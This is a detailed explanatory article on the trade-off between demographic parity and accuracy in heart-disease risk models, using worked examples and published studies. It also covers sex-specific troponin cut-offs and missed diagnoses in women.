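The Cleveland patients were already suspected of having heart disease, which is why so many of them had it. Risk calculators such as PREVENT are meant for mostly healthy populations, where the minimum loss of accuracy is almost useless as a guide.

Take an invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with three levels of ten-year risk.

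| Ten-year risk of a heart attack | Men | Women | Expected heart attacks, men | Expected heart attacks, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 700 | 8 | 14 |
| 6% | 400 | 250 | 24 | 15 |
| 12% | 200 | 50 | 24 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 56 | 35 |

The base rates are 5.6% for men and 3.5% for women, so under parity the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 2.1 percentage points. A model that flags nobody satisfies parity exactly. It is wrong only about the 56 men and 35 women who have heart attacks, which puts the sum of its error rates well above that minimum. No model that uses these risks can have a lower expected error rate, because every patient is more likely than not to stay healthy.

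This measure is flawed because it counts a needless statin prescription as exactly as bad as a missed heart attack. As a result, parity causes no loss by this measure, and the model that scores best is one that never recommends treatment. Doctors prescribe statins to people with a 6% risk because they consider a heart attack far worse than an unneeded prescription.

### What a threshold implies

A better measure has to include the benefits and harms of treatment. Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and everyone who takes it bears some small average harm from side effects, cost and inconvenience. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected gain from treatment is:

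(r × ¼ × the harm of a heart attack) − the harm of taking the statin

The right threshold is the value of r above which the gain is positive. A clinic that sets the threshold at 5% is implicitly judging that giving statins to 80 people does as much harm as one heart attack, since a quarter of 5% is 1 in 80.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to statins in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They estimate that a moderate dose reduces ten-year risk by 27.5%, so a quarter is a realistic figure. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to diabetes screening in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a much-expanded paper with the same title as the 2018 one. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, doctors should test anyone whose risk is above 2%.

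Sex matters a great deal for estimating r, but it does not appear in the formula, so a woman and a man who both have a 6% risk have the same amount to gain from treatment. If a clinic treats a woman at 2% and turns away a man at 6%, it could prevent more heart attacks with the same number of prescriptions by treating him instead. Only a single threshold on accurate risk leaves no such improvement to make.

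### The cost in 2,000 patients

In the invented population, a 5% threshold means treating everyone whose risk is 6% or 12%, which is 600 men and 300 women. The disparate-impact ratio is 0.5. The people treated account for 69 of the 91 expected heart attacks.

Now suppose the clinic adopts parity but can still treat only 900 people, so it has to treat 450 of each sex. The least harmful way to do this is to drop 150 of the men at 6% risk and add 150 of the women at 2%. Without treatment, those men would have 9 heart attacks between them and those women would have 3, so the treated group would now include 63 expected heart attacks instead of 69. If treatment prevents a quarter of them, the clinic prevents 1.5 fewer heart attacks over the ten years.

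Net benefit puts gains and harms on one scale by counting the treated patients who would have had a heart attack and subtracting a penalty for each treated patient who would not have had one. A 5% threshold implies that the clinic is willing to treat 19 patients who would not have had a heart attack for every one who would, so the penalty is 1/19. With a single threshold, the net benefit is 69 − 831/19, or 25.3. Under parity it is 63 − 837/19, or 18.9, which is a quarter less.

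| | Single 5% threshold | Parity, 900 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men treated | 600 | 450 |
| Women treated | 300 | 450 |
| Men's heart attacks covered (sensitivity) | 48 of 56 (86%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Women's heart attacks covered (sensitivity) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Net benefit, men | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Net benefit, women | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Net benefit, total | 25.3 | 18.9 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

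The sensitivities are the best argument for parity in this example. The single threshold misses 40% of women's heart attacks but only 14% of men's. Parity is meant to help women, and it nearly closes that gap by giving statins to a few more women who would have had heart attacks. But the clinic can't tell in advance which women they are, so to reach 3 of them it also treats 147 who would have stayed healthy. As a result, women's net benefit falls by three quarters, a bigger loss than men's.

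Keeping the number of prescriptions fixed is only one way to reach parity. The clinic could also treat fewer men or more women.

| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Heart attacks prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 5% threshold | 600 | 300 | 17.25 | 25.3 |
| Parity, same number treated | 450 | 450 | 15.75 | 18.9 |
| Parity by treating fewer men | 300 | 300 | 12.75 | 22.1 |
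| Parity by treating more women | 600 | 600 | 18.75 | 15.8 |

Treating more women prevents the most heart attacks, so some readers may prefer it. It has the lowest net benefit because 300 more women at 2% risk take a statin that the clinic considers not worth taking at that risk. Someone who thinks statins are less harmful than the clinic assumes should lower the threshold for everybody. If treatment is worthwhile for a woman at 2%, it is also worthwhile for the 400 men at 2%. The clinic would then treat all 2,000 patients, and parity would hold without anyone imposing it.

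Of the three parity rules, treating fewer men has the highest net benefit. This is a problem for anyone who supports parity to help women, because the rule takes statins away from 300 men at 6% risk and helps no women.

### Why parity needs two thresholds

Each parity rule in the table sets different risk cut-offs for men and women. When the clinic treats 450 of each, the cut-off is 6% for men and 2% for women. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in the 2017 paper that the cut-offs will nearly always differ if risk is distributed differently in men and women. Parity requires a clinic to treat the same share of each sex, whatever that share is, and the best it can do is choose the highest-risk patients in each. The same result holds if the clinic has a fixed number of treatments to give.

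A single threshold could still satisfy parity if the same share of each sex happened to be above it. In the 2023 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this almost never happens, in the mathematical sense that a slight change in either sex's risk distribution would make the shares unequal.

Their diabetes example uses real data on about 15,000 American adults and compares Asian and White Americans, whose diabetes rates were 11% and 9%. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, doctors would test 81% of the Asian adults and 69% of the White adults. To test 75% of both groups, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian adults and lower it to 1% for White adults. Some Asian adults would then miss a test they should have, and some White adults would get an unnecessary one. The original testing rates have a ratio of 0.85, so they already pass the four-fifths rule.

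The 2017 paper measures the loss of accuracy in pretrial detention, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. If judges applied a single risk threshold and detained the 30% of defendants most likely to commit a violent crime, they would detain 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white defendants. If they detained the same number under parity, 17% of those detained would be low-risk people whom the single threshold would have released. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%. Recorded arrests are a questionable measure of crime, so these figures depend on the quality of the records even more than the medical figures do.

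A developer can't avoid the double standard by building parity into training instead of openly setting two thresholds. Pfohl and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper that such fairness penalties usually reduce the benefit to patients by moving the threshold, making the scores less well calibrated or making the model less accurate. Poor calibration also changes the threshold, but less visibly. In the clinic with the averaged scores, a score of 25% meant a true risk of 10% for some women and 40% for some men, so a doctor who applied one cut-off to the scores would be applying two cut-offs to the patients' actual risks.

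### When a single threshold is not best

The argument for one threshold depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the recorded outcomes are right. If doctors miss heart attacks in women, a woman with a predicted risk of 2% may have a higher true risk, and the losses in accuracy calculated above are wrong.

For the same threshold to be right for both sexes, treatment must also work equally well and do equal harm in both. If statins prevented a larger share of heart attacks in women, women should have a lower threshold than men. For 2% to be the right threshold for women in the example, statins would have to prevent 62.5% of their heart attacks instead of 25%, or cause only 40% as much harm in women as in men. Pooled results from 27 randomized trials suggest that statins reduce risk by similar proportions in women and men, so a difference that large is very unlikely. If women had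 more side effects than men, their threshold should be higher, and the flag rates would be even further apart.

These reasons support different thresholds for each sex but not parity. A developer who knew the true benefits and harms in each sex could calculate the right threshold for each, but the resulting flag rates would match only by coincidence.

Corbett-Davies and Goel list further exceptions. When there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, a single threshold still prevents the most heart attacks, but policymakers may choose to give one group priority. One person's treatment may also affect other people, as with vaccination, though this matters less for statins because heart attacks aren't contagious.

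### Partial parity

A clinic can also move only part of the way toward parity. In the invented population, it could aim for the four-fifths rule by treating 500 men and 400 women. Treatment would cover 65 heart attacks, and the net benefit would be 21.1. Compared with ignoring parity, this would take two thirds as many swaps as full parity and lose two thirds as much net benefit.

The loss grows in a straight line only because the example has just three levels of risk. In a real population, the first men to lose treatment would have a risk just above 5% and the first women to gain it would have a risk just below, so the first swaps would add almost nothing to the loss. Later swaps would involve patients further from the threshold and would add more. A modest move towards parity may therefore cause only a small loss, as it did in the census experiment. Even so, Corbett-Davies and colleagues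 say in the 2023 paper that their criticism applies in spirit to approximate constraints as well.

Another compromise is to require equal flag rates only among patients who share certain characteristics, such as age. In the Broward County data, requiring parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions raised violent crime by an estimated 4%, compared with 9% for full parity. The result depends heavily on which characteristics are matched. With heart disease, some conflict between parity and accuracy would remain even if the developer matched patients on all the usual risk factors. The 65-year-old man and woman in the PREVENT example differed only in sex, yet their risks fell on opposite sides of the threshold for a statin.

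Developers usually look for a compromise by training the model with several values of λ, the weight on the fairness penalty, and plotting accuracy against fairness. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, warn that this method can miss some of the best compromises. If the curve of best possible models bends inwards, no value of λ will produce the models in the bend, and accuracy may drop suddenly from one value to the next. They recommend minimizing the larger of the weighted inaccuracy and the weighted unfairness instead. This can in principle reach every point on the curve and takes no more computing power.

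## What happened when researchers imposed parity or removed sex from a model?

Few researchers have imposed demographic parity on a medical model and measured the effect on accuracy. In the largest experiment, parity between men and women sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly, but the models predicted hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions, not heart disease. Most researchers who work on heart disease have instead tried to equalize error rates or removed sex from the inputs. Removing sex has rarely closed the gaps between men and women.

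### Parity penalties in hospital models

Pfohl and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on three American databases: Stanford's hospital records (198,644 patients), insurance claims (about 8.1 million patients) and intensive-care records from a Boston hospital (26,170 patients). Depending on the database, the networks predicted whether patients would die in hospital, stay a long time or return within 30 days of going home. The researchers compared groups by sex, by age, or by race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each combination, they tried six fairness penalties at ten strengths, for a total of 1,500 versions.

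Two of the six penalties target demographic parity. In the simpler one, the network scores a batch of patients, and the training program then subtracts the average score for all patients from each group's average. The sum of the squared differences is the violation that λ multiplies.

In the hypothetical clinic, the women's average score was 16%, the men's was 25% and the average for everyone was 20.5%. The penalty before multiplying by λ is therefore 0.045² + 0.045², or about 0.004. The prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, is 0.447. If the clinic switched to the averaged scores that satisfy parity, the penalty would fall to zero but the error would rise to 0.466. With λ at 1, the original scores have the lower total (0.451 against 0.466), so training would go only part of the way to parity. With λ at 10, their total rises to 0.487, and the parity scores are better. (Pfohl and colleagues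 apply the penalty to the logarithm of the risk, so their numbers would differ.)

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal flag rates, so a model can bring this penalty to zero and still violate parity. The second parity penalty avoids this problem by comparing the full score distributions.

The paper's abstract describes a nearly universal loss of performance within groups, but the detailed results are more favourable to parity. With few exceptions, the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds made predictions worse for every group, and the loss grew with λ. The parity penalties varied more: some reduced performance just as much, some changed it very little, and a few improved it for one group. For example, a penalty for parity between racial and ethnic groups raised the AUROC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

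The clearest result for sex came from the model predicting readmission at Stanford, where the parity penalty had little effect on accuracy or calibration for either women or men. One likely reason is that the sexes differed less on readmission than on the other outcomes.

| Outcome at Stanford | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.59 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 16.6% | 24.4% | 0.68 |
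| Readmission within 30 days | 4.5% | 5.7% | 0.79 |

A gap of 1.2 percentage points is easy to remove, but in Tromsø, men in their early fifties had heart attacks at five times the rate of women. The readmission result is therefore weak evidence of how much parity would worsen a heart-attack model's predictions for that age group.

Parity between the sexes also conflicted with equal opportunity in the insurance data, where penalizing violations of either criterion worked against the other for both long stays and readmissions. For readmission at Stanford, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty increased the violation between the sexes that it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

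Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which adds a penalty for unfairness, may exaggerate the trade-offs. Setting a firm limit on unfairness and looking for the most accurate model within it might reduce accuracy less.

### Attempts at parity in heart-disease models

Yesmin's experiment with ECGs, one of the few attempts to move a heart-disease model towards parity, partly succeeded. Yesmin describes the AUROC as "maintained" but doesn't report the original network's AUROC, so readers can't tell whether the change lowered it.

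An earlier study also reported the disparate-impact ratio, using the records of 109,490 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Its several machine-learning models of cardiovascular risk flagged men at 1.54 to 1.59 times the rate of women, and their sensitivity differed between the sexes by about 13 percentage points. Most of the models still had smaller gaps than the Pooled Cohort Equations.

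The most effective remedy they tried was to resample the training data so that cardiovascular disease was equally common in each group. This reduced both gaps between the sexes, though it often lowered accuracy slightly. Resampling to give each group the same number of patients didn't reliably help, which makes sense because it doesn't change how common the disease is in each group.

Resampling by disease rate, however, trains the model on an artificial population in which women and men have the same base rate. Unless the developer corrects the scores afterwards, the model will tend to overestimate women's risk, underestimate men's, or both. Parity again conflicts with calibration, this time because of the choice of training data rather than a penalty.

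Some papers use "parity" to mean equal accuracy across groups rather than equal flag rates. *Predicting Angiographic Disease Status* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2021) penalized a model for differences in accuracy between four groups defined by age and sex, using data on 920 patients from hospitals in the United States, Hungary and Switzerland. The penalty narrowed those differences and lowered overall accuracy from 87.9% to 87.0%. Adversarial training to erase information about the groups lowered overall accuracy to 83.7% and widened the differences.

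These results deserve little weight. The smallest group, older women, had only 45 patients. The paper also lists a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 70% for the ordinary model. Under the usual definitions, a model with those error rates can't be right 88% of the time, so either the paper defines the rates differently or the table contains a mistake.

### Equalizing errors instead

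In a 2019 paper, Pfohl and colleagues used adversarial debiasing to try to give heart-disease models equalized odds. They trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from the model's score and the patient's actual outcome. If more men than women have heart attacks, the model can give men higher scores on average without making gender easier to predict, because the second network already receives the outcome. A method that aims at parity would withhold the outcome, so the second network could use any difference in average scores to predict gender.

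| AUROC | Ordinary model | Trained for equalized odds by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.773 | 0.743 |
| Women | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.769 | 0.731 |

The model became worse at ranking patients of both sexes, especially men. At a threshold of 7.5%, the difference between the sexes in false negative rates almost disappeared, while the relative difference in false positive rates only halved. The threshold is an awkward choice because it comes from guidelines on ten-year risk, and the patients' follow-up averaged 2.9 years.

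Pfohl and colleagues also report that calibration improved, citing a fall in the Brier score from 0.0143 to 0.0138. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for no event), so lower is better. But only 1.35% of the patients had an event. A model that gave every patient a risk of 1.35% would score about 0.0133, better than either network, and would be useless for choosing whom to treat. The small improvement is therefore not good evidence that the fairer model's risks were more trustworthy.

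Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tested another adversarial method on two small public datasets. One covers 299 patients with heart failure, 96 of whom died. The other covers patients with suspected coronary disease, 522 of them in the training set. The method builds a model from many small decision trees while an opposing model is trained to detect each patient's sex. Its inventors designed it for either parity or equalized odds, but Straw and colleagues judged it by equalized odds.

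In the coronary data, the difference in false negative rates between the sexes fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. The method had almost no effect in the heart-failure data, where the difference fell from 0.21 to 0.20 and accuracy from 71.3% to 71.2%.

### Removing sex from small datasets

The Vanderbilt researchers also removed protected attributes such as race and gender from the inputs. For most of their models, this did not significantly reduce the gaps, including the one measured by the disparate-impact ratio. This is the most direct evidence from heart-disease models that a sex-blind model can still violate parity.

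Straw and colleagues also removed sex, but they compared missed cases rather than flag rates. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained and tested each version 100 times on different random splits of the data. In every comparison in the table, the model missed a larger share of women's cases than of men's.

| Difference in false negative rates (percentage points) | With sex | Without sex |
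|---|---|---|
| Heart failure: deaths missed | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Coronary disease: cases missed | 11.7 | 12.5 |

Removing sex seems to have halved the gap in the heart-failure data and slightly widened it in the coronary data, but another experiment by Straw and colleagues suggests that the halving may be noise. They also trained models on women only. Sex is then the same for every patient, so the model can't learn anything from it, and removing it should make almost no difference. Yet removing it changed the gap by 3.5 points in the heart-failure data and 3.6 points in the coronary data, almost as much as the apparent 3.7-point improvement in the original heart-failure experiment.

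The results are so unstable because they depend on few patients. Only 34 women in the heart-failure data died, so a test set with 30% of the patients would include about ten of them. If the model missed one more of those deaths, women's false negative rate would rise by about ten points.

In the heart-failure data, women and men died at almost the same rate, 32.4% and 32.0%, so parity did not conflict with the base rates. The model still missed a larger share of deaths among women than among men. The cause may be the small number of women, or measurements that predict death less well in women than in men, but it can't be a lower base rate among women.

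### Deleting sex from a large survey model

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 people to a 2022 US telephone survey. Of these people, 25,108 said that a doctor had diagnosed them with a heart attack. The task was to identify them from 37 pieces of information, such as age, sex, smoking, weight and general health.

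The team's main model adds up separate contributions from each input and from selected pairs of inputs, such as sex and age, so researchers can delete every term that involves sex without changing the rest. The team chose a threshold meant to find at least 85% of past heart attacks. At that threshold, the model found 89.0% of men's heart attacks and 75.4% of women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs.

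The team then tried several ways to equalize sensitivity, which is the goal of equal opportunity, not demographic parity. In the table, specificity is the share of people without a heart attack whom the model does not flag.

| Change to the model | Gap in sensitivity (points) | Gap in false positive rate (points) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 14.1 | 67.9% |
| Weaken the sex terms | 4.1 | 4.2 | 67.0% |
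| Delete the sex terms | 4.3 | 6.4 | 64.8% |
| Set a threshold for each sex | 1.3 | 0.7 | 66.3% |
| Reweight the training data | 0.9 | 0.4 | 66.2% |

Deleting the sex terms left a larger gap between the sexes than setting a separate threshold for each, and it reduced specificity the most. Across the whole survey, it would add about 13,000 false alarms, compared with about 6,700 for separate thresholds. Separate thresholds were therefore fairer by this measure and more accurate than removing sex from the model.

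Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that other inputs, acting as proxies for sex, account for most of the disparity. Their figures don't support this well, because deleting the sex terms removed two thirds of the gap. The remaining third may favour the other sex. The table gives the size of each gap but not which sex it favours. Weakening the sex terms reduced the gap in false positive rates to 4.2 points, but deleting them increased it to 6.4. The most likely explanation is that deletion overcorrected, so the model flagged women too readily and missed more of the men's heart attacks.

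An overshoot could happen if women who have never had a heart attack report more of the health problems that raise the score. The sex terms would have been offsetting this, so removing them would make those women's scores too high.

Deleting the sex terms from a finished model is also different from training a new model without sex. In the finished model, the contributions of weight and smoking were estimated with the sex terms present. A new model could give those inputs more influence to make up for the missing information, so its gap might be larger or smaller than 4.3 points.

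Separate thresholds came close to demographic parity, although nobody was aiming for it. About 94% of respondents had never had a heart attack, so the share of people flagged depends mainly on the false positive rate, and the gap in that rate between the sexes fell to 0.7 points. However, among the people flagged, the difference between the sexes in the share who had had a heart attack rose from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

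The survey can't show how well any of these changes would work for predicting future heart attacks. It was done by phone and left out people who had died of heart attacks, and some answers, such as poor general health, may describe the effects of a heart attack rather than its causes.

### Why using sex doesn't remove the gap either

Models that make full use of sex also have the gap in sensitivity, so leaving out sex is not what causes it. In *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction*, researchers predicted risk separately in each sex, using data on 121,724 men and 182,632 women in the UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers. The models ranked women by risk at least as well as they ranked men, with C-statistics (similar to the AUROC) of 0.69 to 0.72 for women and 0.67 to 0.71 for men.

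At a ten-year risk threshold of 7.5%, sensitivity was between 65% and 68% in men and between 24% and 33% in women, depending on the model. During about twelve years of follow-up, 9.8% of the men and 5.0% of the women developed cardiovascular disease. Many of the women who developed it had a predicted risk below 7.5%, as one would expect when most women are at low risk. A model can rank women's risk well and still miss most of those who develop the disease if few women reach the threshold.

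Dropping sex from such a model would usually raise women's scores and lower men's, so it could narrow the gap in sensitivity. The two 65-year-olds in the PREVENT example differed only in sex, and the woman's risk was 4.4% and the man's 6.1%. A model without sex as an input would have to give them the same risk, perhaps 5.2%, which would put both above the 5% threshold for a statin. The model would close the gap between them by overestimating her risk and underestimating his.

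### How other inputs reveal sex

Real male and female patients differ in more than the sex field, and a model can use those differences. Suppose men in a population average 176 cm in height and women 162 cm, and heights in each sex follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm. Guessing that everyone taller than 169 cm is a man and everyone shorter is a woman would be right about 84% of the time.

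Several clues together indicate a person's sex more reliably than one. In this population, if there are equal numbers of each sex, the odds that a person who is 176 cm tall is male are about 7 to 1. Suppose this person also has HDL cholesterol below 40 mg/dL, as 21.7% of American men and 6.8% of American women do. If height and HDL are unrelated within each sex, that multiplies the odds by 3.2, to about 24 to 1, or a 96% chance that the person is male.

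If developers train a heart-disease model without sex as a predictor, it associates being taller with having more heart attacks, because more tall people are men. It then overestimates risk for tall women and underestimates it for short men. This is worse than a crude adjustment for sex, because among people of the same sex, taller people tend to have slightly less coronary disease.

The effect of removing sex from a model depends on how well the remaining inputs reveal it. If they reveal it perfectly, a flexible model can make the same predictions as before, and the flag rates don't change. If they reveal nothing about it, men and women with the same other characteristics get the same risk estimate, a blend of the male and female risks. A developer who removes sex to bring a model closer to parity is therefore relying on the other inputs to reveal little about sex.

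*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. The researchers compared several models that predict the time until an event, including one without sex, and measured how well each ranked people of one sex against people of the other. The model without sex had only a small disparity when sex was uncorrelated with the other inputs, but it had the largest disparity of all the models once the researchers introduced a correlation. This measure concerns ranking, not flag rates, but the difference between men's and women's predicted risks also grew.

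Proxies can also be hard to find and remove. A developer might drop height but keep weight, kidney function and medical history. Removing every variable that differs between the sexes would eliminate most predictors of heart disease, including cholesterol and smoking.

### When adding sex makes predictions worse

Sex usually contains useful information, but giving it to a model doesn't guarantee better predictions for everyone. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) explains how it can fail to help. Many models make one fixed adjustment for being female and another for being young. If being both young and female has a different effect from the sum of the two, these models can't represent it.

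Their invented example has 101 patients. All the young men and older women have the disease, and none of the young women or older men do.

| Group | Patients | With disease | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

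Without sex and age, the model can do no better than predict that nobody has the disease. Adding them halves the total number of errors, but all the remaining errors are for young women, which a developer who checked only the total would miss.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then compared models with and without group attributes, usually sex and age, on six medical datasets. On four of the datasets, the most common method of adding the attributes left at least one group significantly worse off. That group would have had fewer errors with the model without the attributes, or if its members had misreported their sex or age.

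In one dataset, on heart disease, adding sex and age raised the overall error rate by 1.3 percentage points, to 19.7%, and raised it by 6.8 points in the worst-affected group. But the dataset has only 181 patients, and a fifth of them, about 36, are in the test set, so a difference of 1.3 points corresponds to less than one patient.

In a set of 5,289 heart patients in intensive care, adding sex and age to the model lowered the error rate by 0.3 points, and no group's error rate rose by more than 0.1 points. Training a separate model for each group lowered the overall error rate by 2.2 points and one group's by 7.9, with practically no increase for any group. But in a smaller set of 1,341 such patients, separate models raised the overall error rate by 0.9 points and one group's by 8.6. Separate models can represent any difference between groups, but each is trained on fewer patients.

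Another analysis of the British volunteers, *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank*, suggests that this can be a problem for women even in a large study. Models trained on both sexes predicted women's disease better than models trained only on women. For men, the men-only models were best for hypertension and for cardiovascular disease as a whole. There were fewer cases among women, so the men's records may have given the models useful extra examples.

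None of these experiments isolates the effect of sex, because Suriyakumar and colleagues added it together with age, and the British researchers changed which patients they trained on. The experiments still weaken the assumption that a model with sex must be at least as good for women as a model without it. PREVENT's developers had data on millions of patients, enough to fit separate equations for women and men. A hospital with data on a few hundred can follow Suriyakumar and colleagues' advice to train one additional model without sex, then compare the two models' errors within each group.

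## Could women's lower recorded rates reflect missed disease?

The strongest statistical case for demographic parity is that doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men, so a model trained on their records reproduces those omissions. This is label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome. If women really had as much heart disease as men, flagging women less often would be a mistake. A calibration check would not reveal it, because it would compare the model's predictions with the same faulty records.

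### Missed diagnoses and missed referrals

*Young Women Are 7 Times More Likely Than Men to Be Sent Home* (Cassella, 2026) repeats a claim about heart attacks that probably comes from a study of American emergency departments by Pope and colleagues (2000). In that study, doctors sent home 41 of about 1,850 patients who were having a heart attack or unstable angina. Women under 55 had 6.7 times the odds of being sent home, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 32.5. If doctors send home 2% of other patients, 6.7 times the odds means they send home about 12% of young women. That would be a serious failure, but most young women's heart attacks would still be recorded.

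A late diagnosis also differs from a missed one. Researchers at the University of Leeds studied about 600,000 British heart attack patients and found that women were 50% more likely than men to get a wrong diagnosis at first. The delay can be fatal, but the researchers could count these errors only because the hospitals eventually recorded the right diagnosis. A model trained on the final diagnoses would therefore have the correct labels for these patients.

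The evidence on referral is more consistent. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, 2015) followed 1,126 consecutive patients with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina at an Edinburgh hospital. When the hospital's usual blood test detected a heart attack, 80% of the women and 95% of the men saw a cardiologist. Only 47% of the women had angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, compared with 74% of the men. The women were older, which explains some of the difference in care, but a difference remained among patients of similar ages.

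Many studies also include relatively few women. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) included all eligible patients at ten Scottish hospitals, and 47% were women, compared with 32% in the Cleveland dataset. Straw and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on machine learning for heart failure and found that women were under-represented in those that reported sex. Only three of the 60 pointed out differences in performance between the sexes.

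Having too few women in a dataset makes a model's estimates for them less certain, but it doesn't directly lower their recorded rate of disease. A study of 30 women and 70 men can still record the right rate for each sex. The shortage affects the records indirectly when researchers use mostly male data to set a diagnostic standard. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) reports that doctors have relied on such standards for years.

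### How referral shaped the Cleveland data

The patients in the Cleveland dataset had all been referred by their doctors for angiography in the early 1980s. All of them had the test, so doctors' suspicions had little influence on the labels, but they did determine who was in the dataset. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men see a doctor about chest pain.

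| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with chest pain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with narrowed arteries | 150 | 300 |
| Referred, with narrowed arteries | 60 (40%) | 180 (60%) |
| Referred, without narrowed arteries | 170 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| Share of referred patients with narrowed arteries | 26% | 56% |

The last row nearly matches the real Cleveland figures of 26% and 55%, although the true rates in this example are 15% and 30%. If doctors had referred 60% of the women with narrowed arteries, as they did for men, the women's figure would have been 35%. Many other combinations of true rates and referral rates would also produce 26% and 55%, and nobody can tell which is right without knowing about the patients who weren't referred.

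The Cleveland base rates therefore can't show how common heart disease is in women, or whether doctors overlooked it. Imposing parity on a Cleveland model would equalize flag rates among people doctors had already chosen to investigate, but any women they overlooked would still be missing from the data.

Angiography can also miss disease, because it shows narrowed arteries and some women have heart attacks without them. According to the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis of women* (2026), causes of heart attack that are more common in women include a tear in the artery wall and an artery spasm. A dataset that defines disease as a narrowed artery may count a woman who had one of these heart attacks as healthy.

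### Why one troponin cut-off misses women's heart attacks

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, and doctors measure it to diagnose heart attacks. Healthy people have a little in their blood too, so laboratories need a cut-off. The international standard is the 99th centile, the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. For the test that Shah and colleagues studied, the cut-off was 16 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for women, 34 for men and 26 for both sexes combined.

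The hospital's older test could not measure such low levels reliably, so its laboratory used a cut-off of 50 ng/L for everyone. That was about one and a half times the upper limit for healthy men, but three times the limit for healthy women. A woman could have a heart attack with a troponin of 40 ng/L and still test negative.

Shah and colleagues ran a newer, high-sensitivity test on the same patients without telling their doctors the results. Two cardiologists then reviewed each case under three rules. The table shows the number of type 1 heart attacks, which start with a problem in a coronary artery, usually a damaged plaque.

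| Rule | Women with a heart attack | Men with a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 ng/L for everyone | 55 | 117 |
| New test, 26 ng/L for everyone | 80 | 142 |
| New test, 16 ng/L for women and 34 for men | 111 | 131 |

Judged by the better test with separate cut-offs for women and men, the older test had missed 56 of 111 heart attacks in women (50%) and 14 of 131 in men (11%). Of the 56 additional diagnoses in women, 25 came from the better test and 31 from the lower cut-off. Separate cut-offs also removed the diagnosis from 11 men who had met the shared cut-off of 26.

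Any test finds more disease if the cut-off is lower, so the extra diagnoses alone are weak evidence of missed disease. The women's later outcomes are better evidence. Within a year, 25% of the newly identified women had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women whom the older test had identified and 4% of those without a heart attack. Raised troponin can also be a sign of other serious illnesses, so these outcomes show that the women were at high risk more clearly than they show that the diagnosis was right.

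This remedy uses sex more openly than the old rule did. A laboratory that ignored sex would have to go back to a single cut-off. The remedy also doesn't impose demographic parity, because it fixes the share of healthy people who test positive at 1% for each sex but lets the share of patients who test positive vary with how many are ill.

### What the trials found

High-STEACS, the Scottish trial that Lee and colleagues analysed by sex, tested the new cut-offs on 48,282 patients. The researchers randomly assigned ten hospitals to switch from the older test to the new one either early or late. The laboratories ran both tests throughout but told doctors the result of only one, so the researchers could compare the tests in the same patients. The table shows what each test would have found.

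| Share of patients tested | Women | Men | Women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-muscle injury, older test | 15.6% | 19.7% | 0.79 |
| Heart-muscle injury, new test and cut-offs | 22.1% | 20.9% | 1.06 |
| Type 1 heart attack, older test | 7.3% | 11.6% | 0.63 |
| Type 1 heart attack, new test and cut-offs | 9.2% | 12.0% | 0.76 |

The first two rows are probably the best evidence for parity. With the older test, the ratio for heart-muscle injury narrowly failed the four-fifths rule, and better measurement closed the gap without anyone aiming for equal rates. But heart-muscle injury can occur without a heart attack. Only 32% of the newly identified women with an agreed diagnosis had a type 1 heart attack, and about half had damage not caused by a lack of blood to the heart. For type 1 heart attacks, better measurement closed about a third of the gap.

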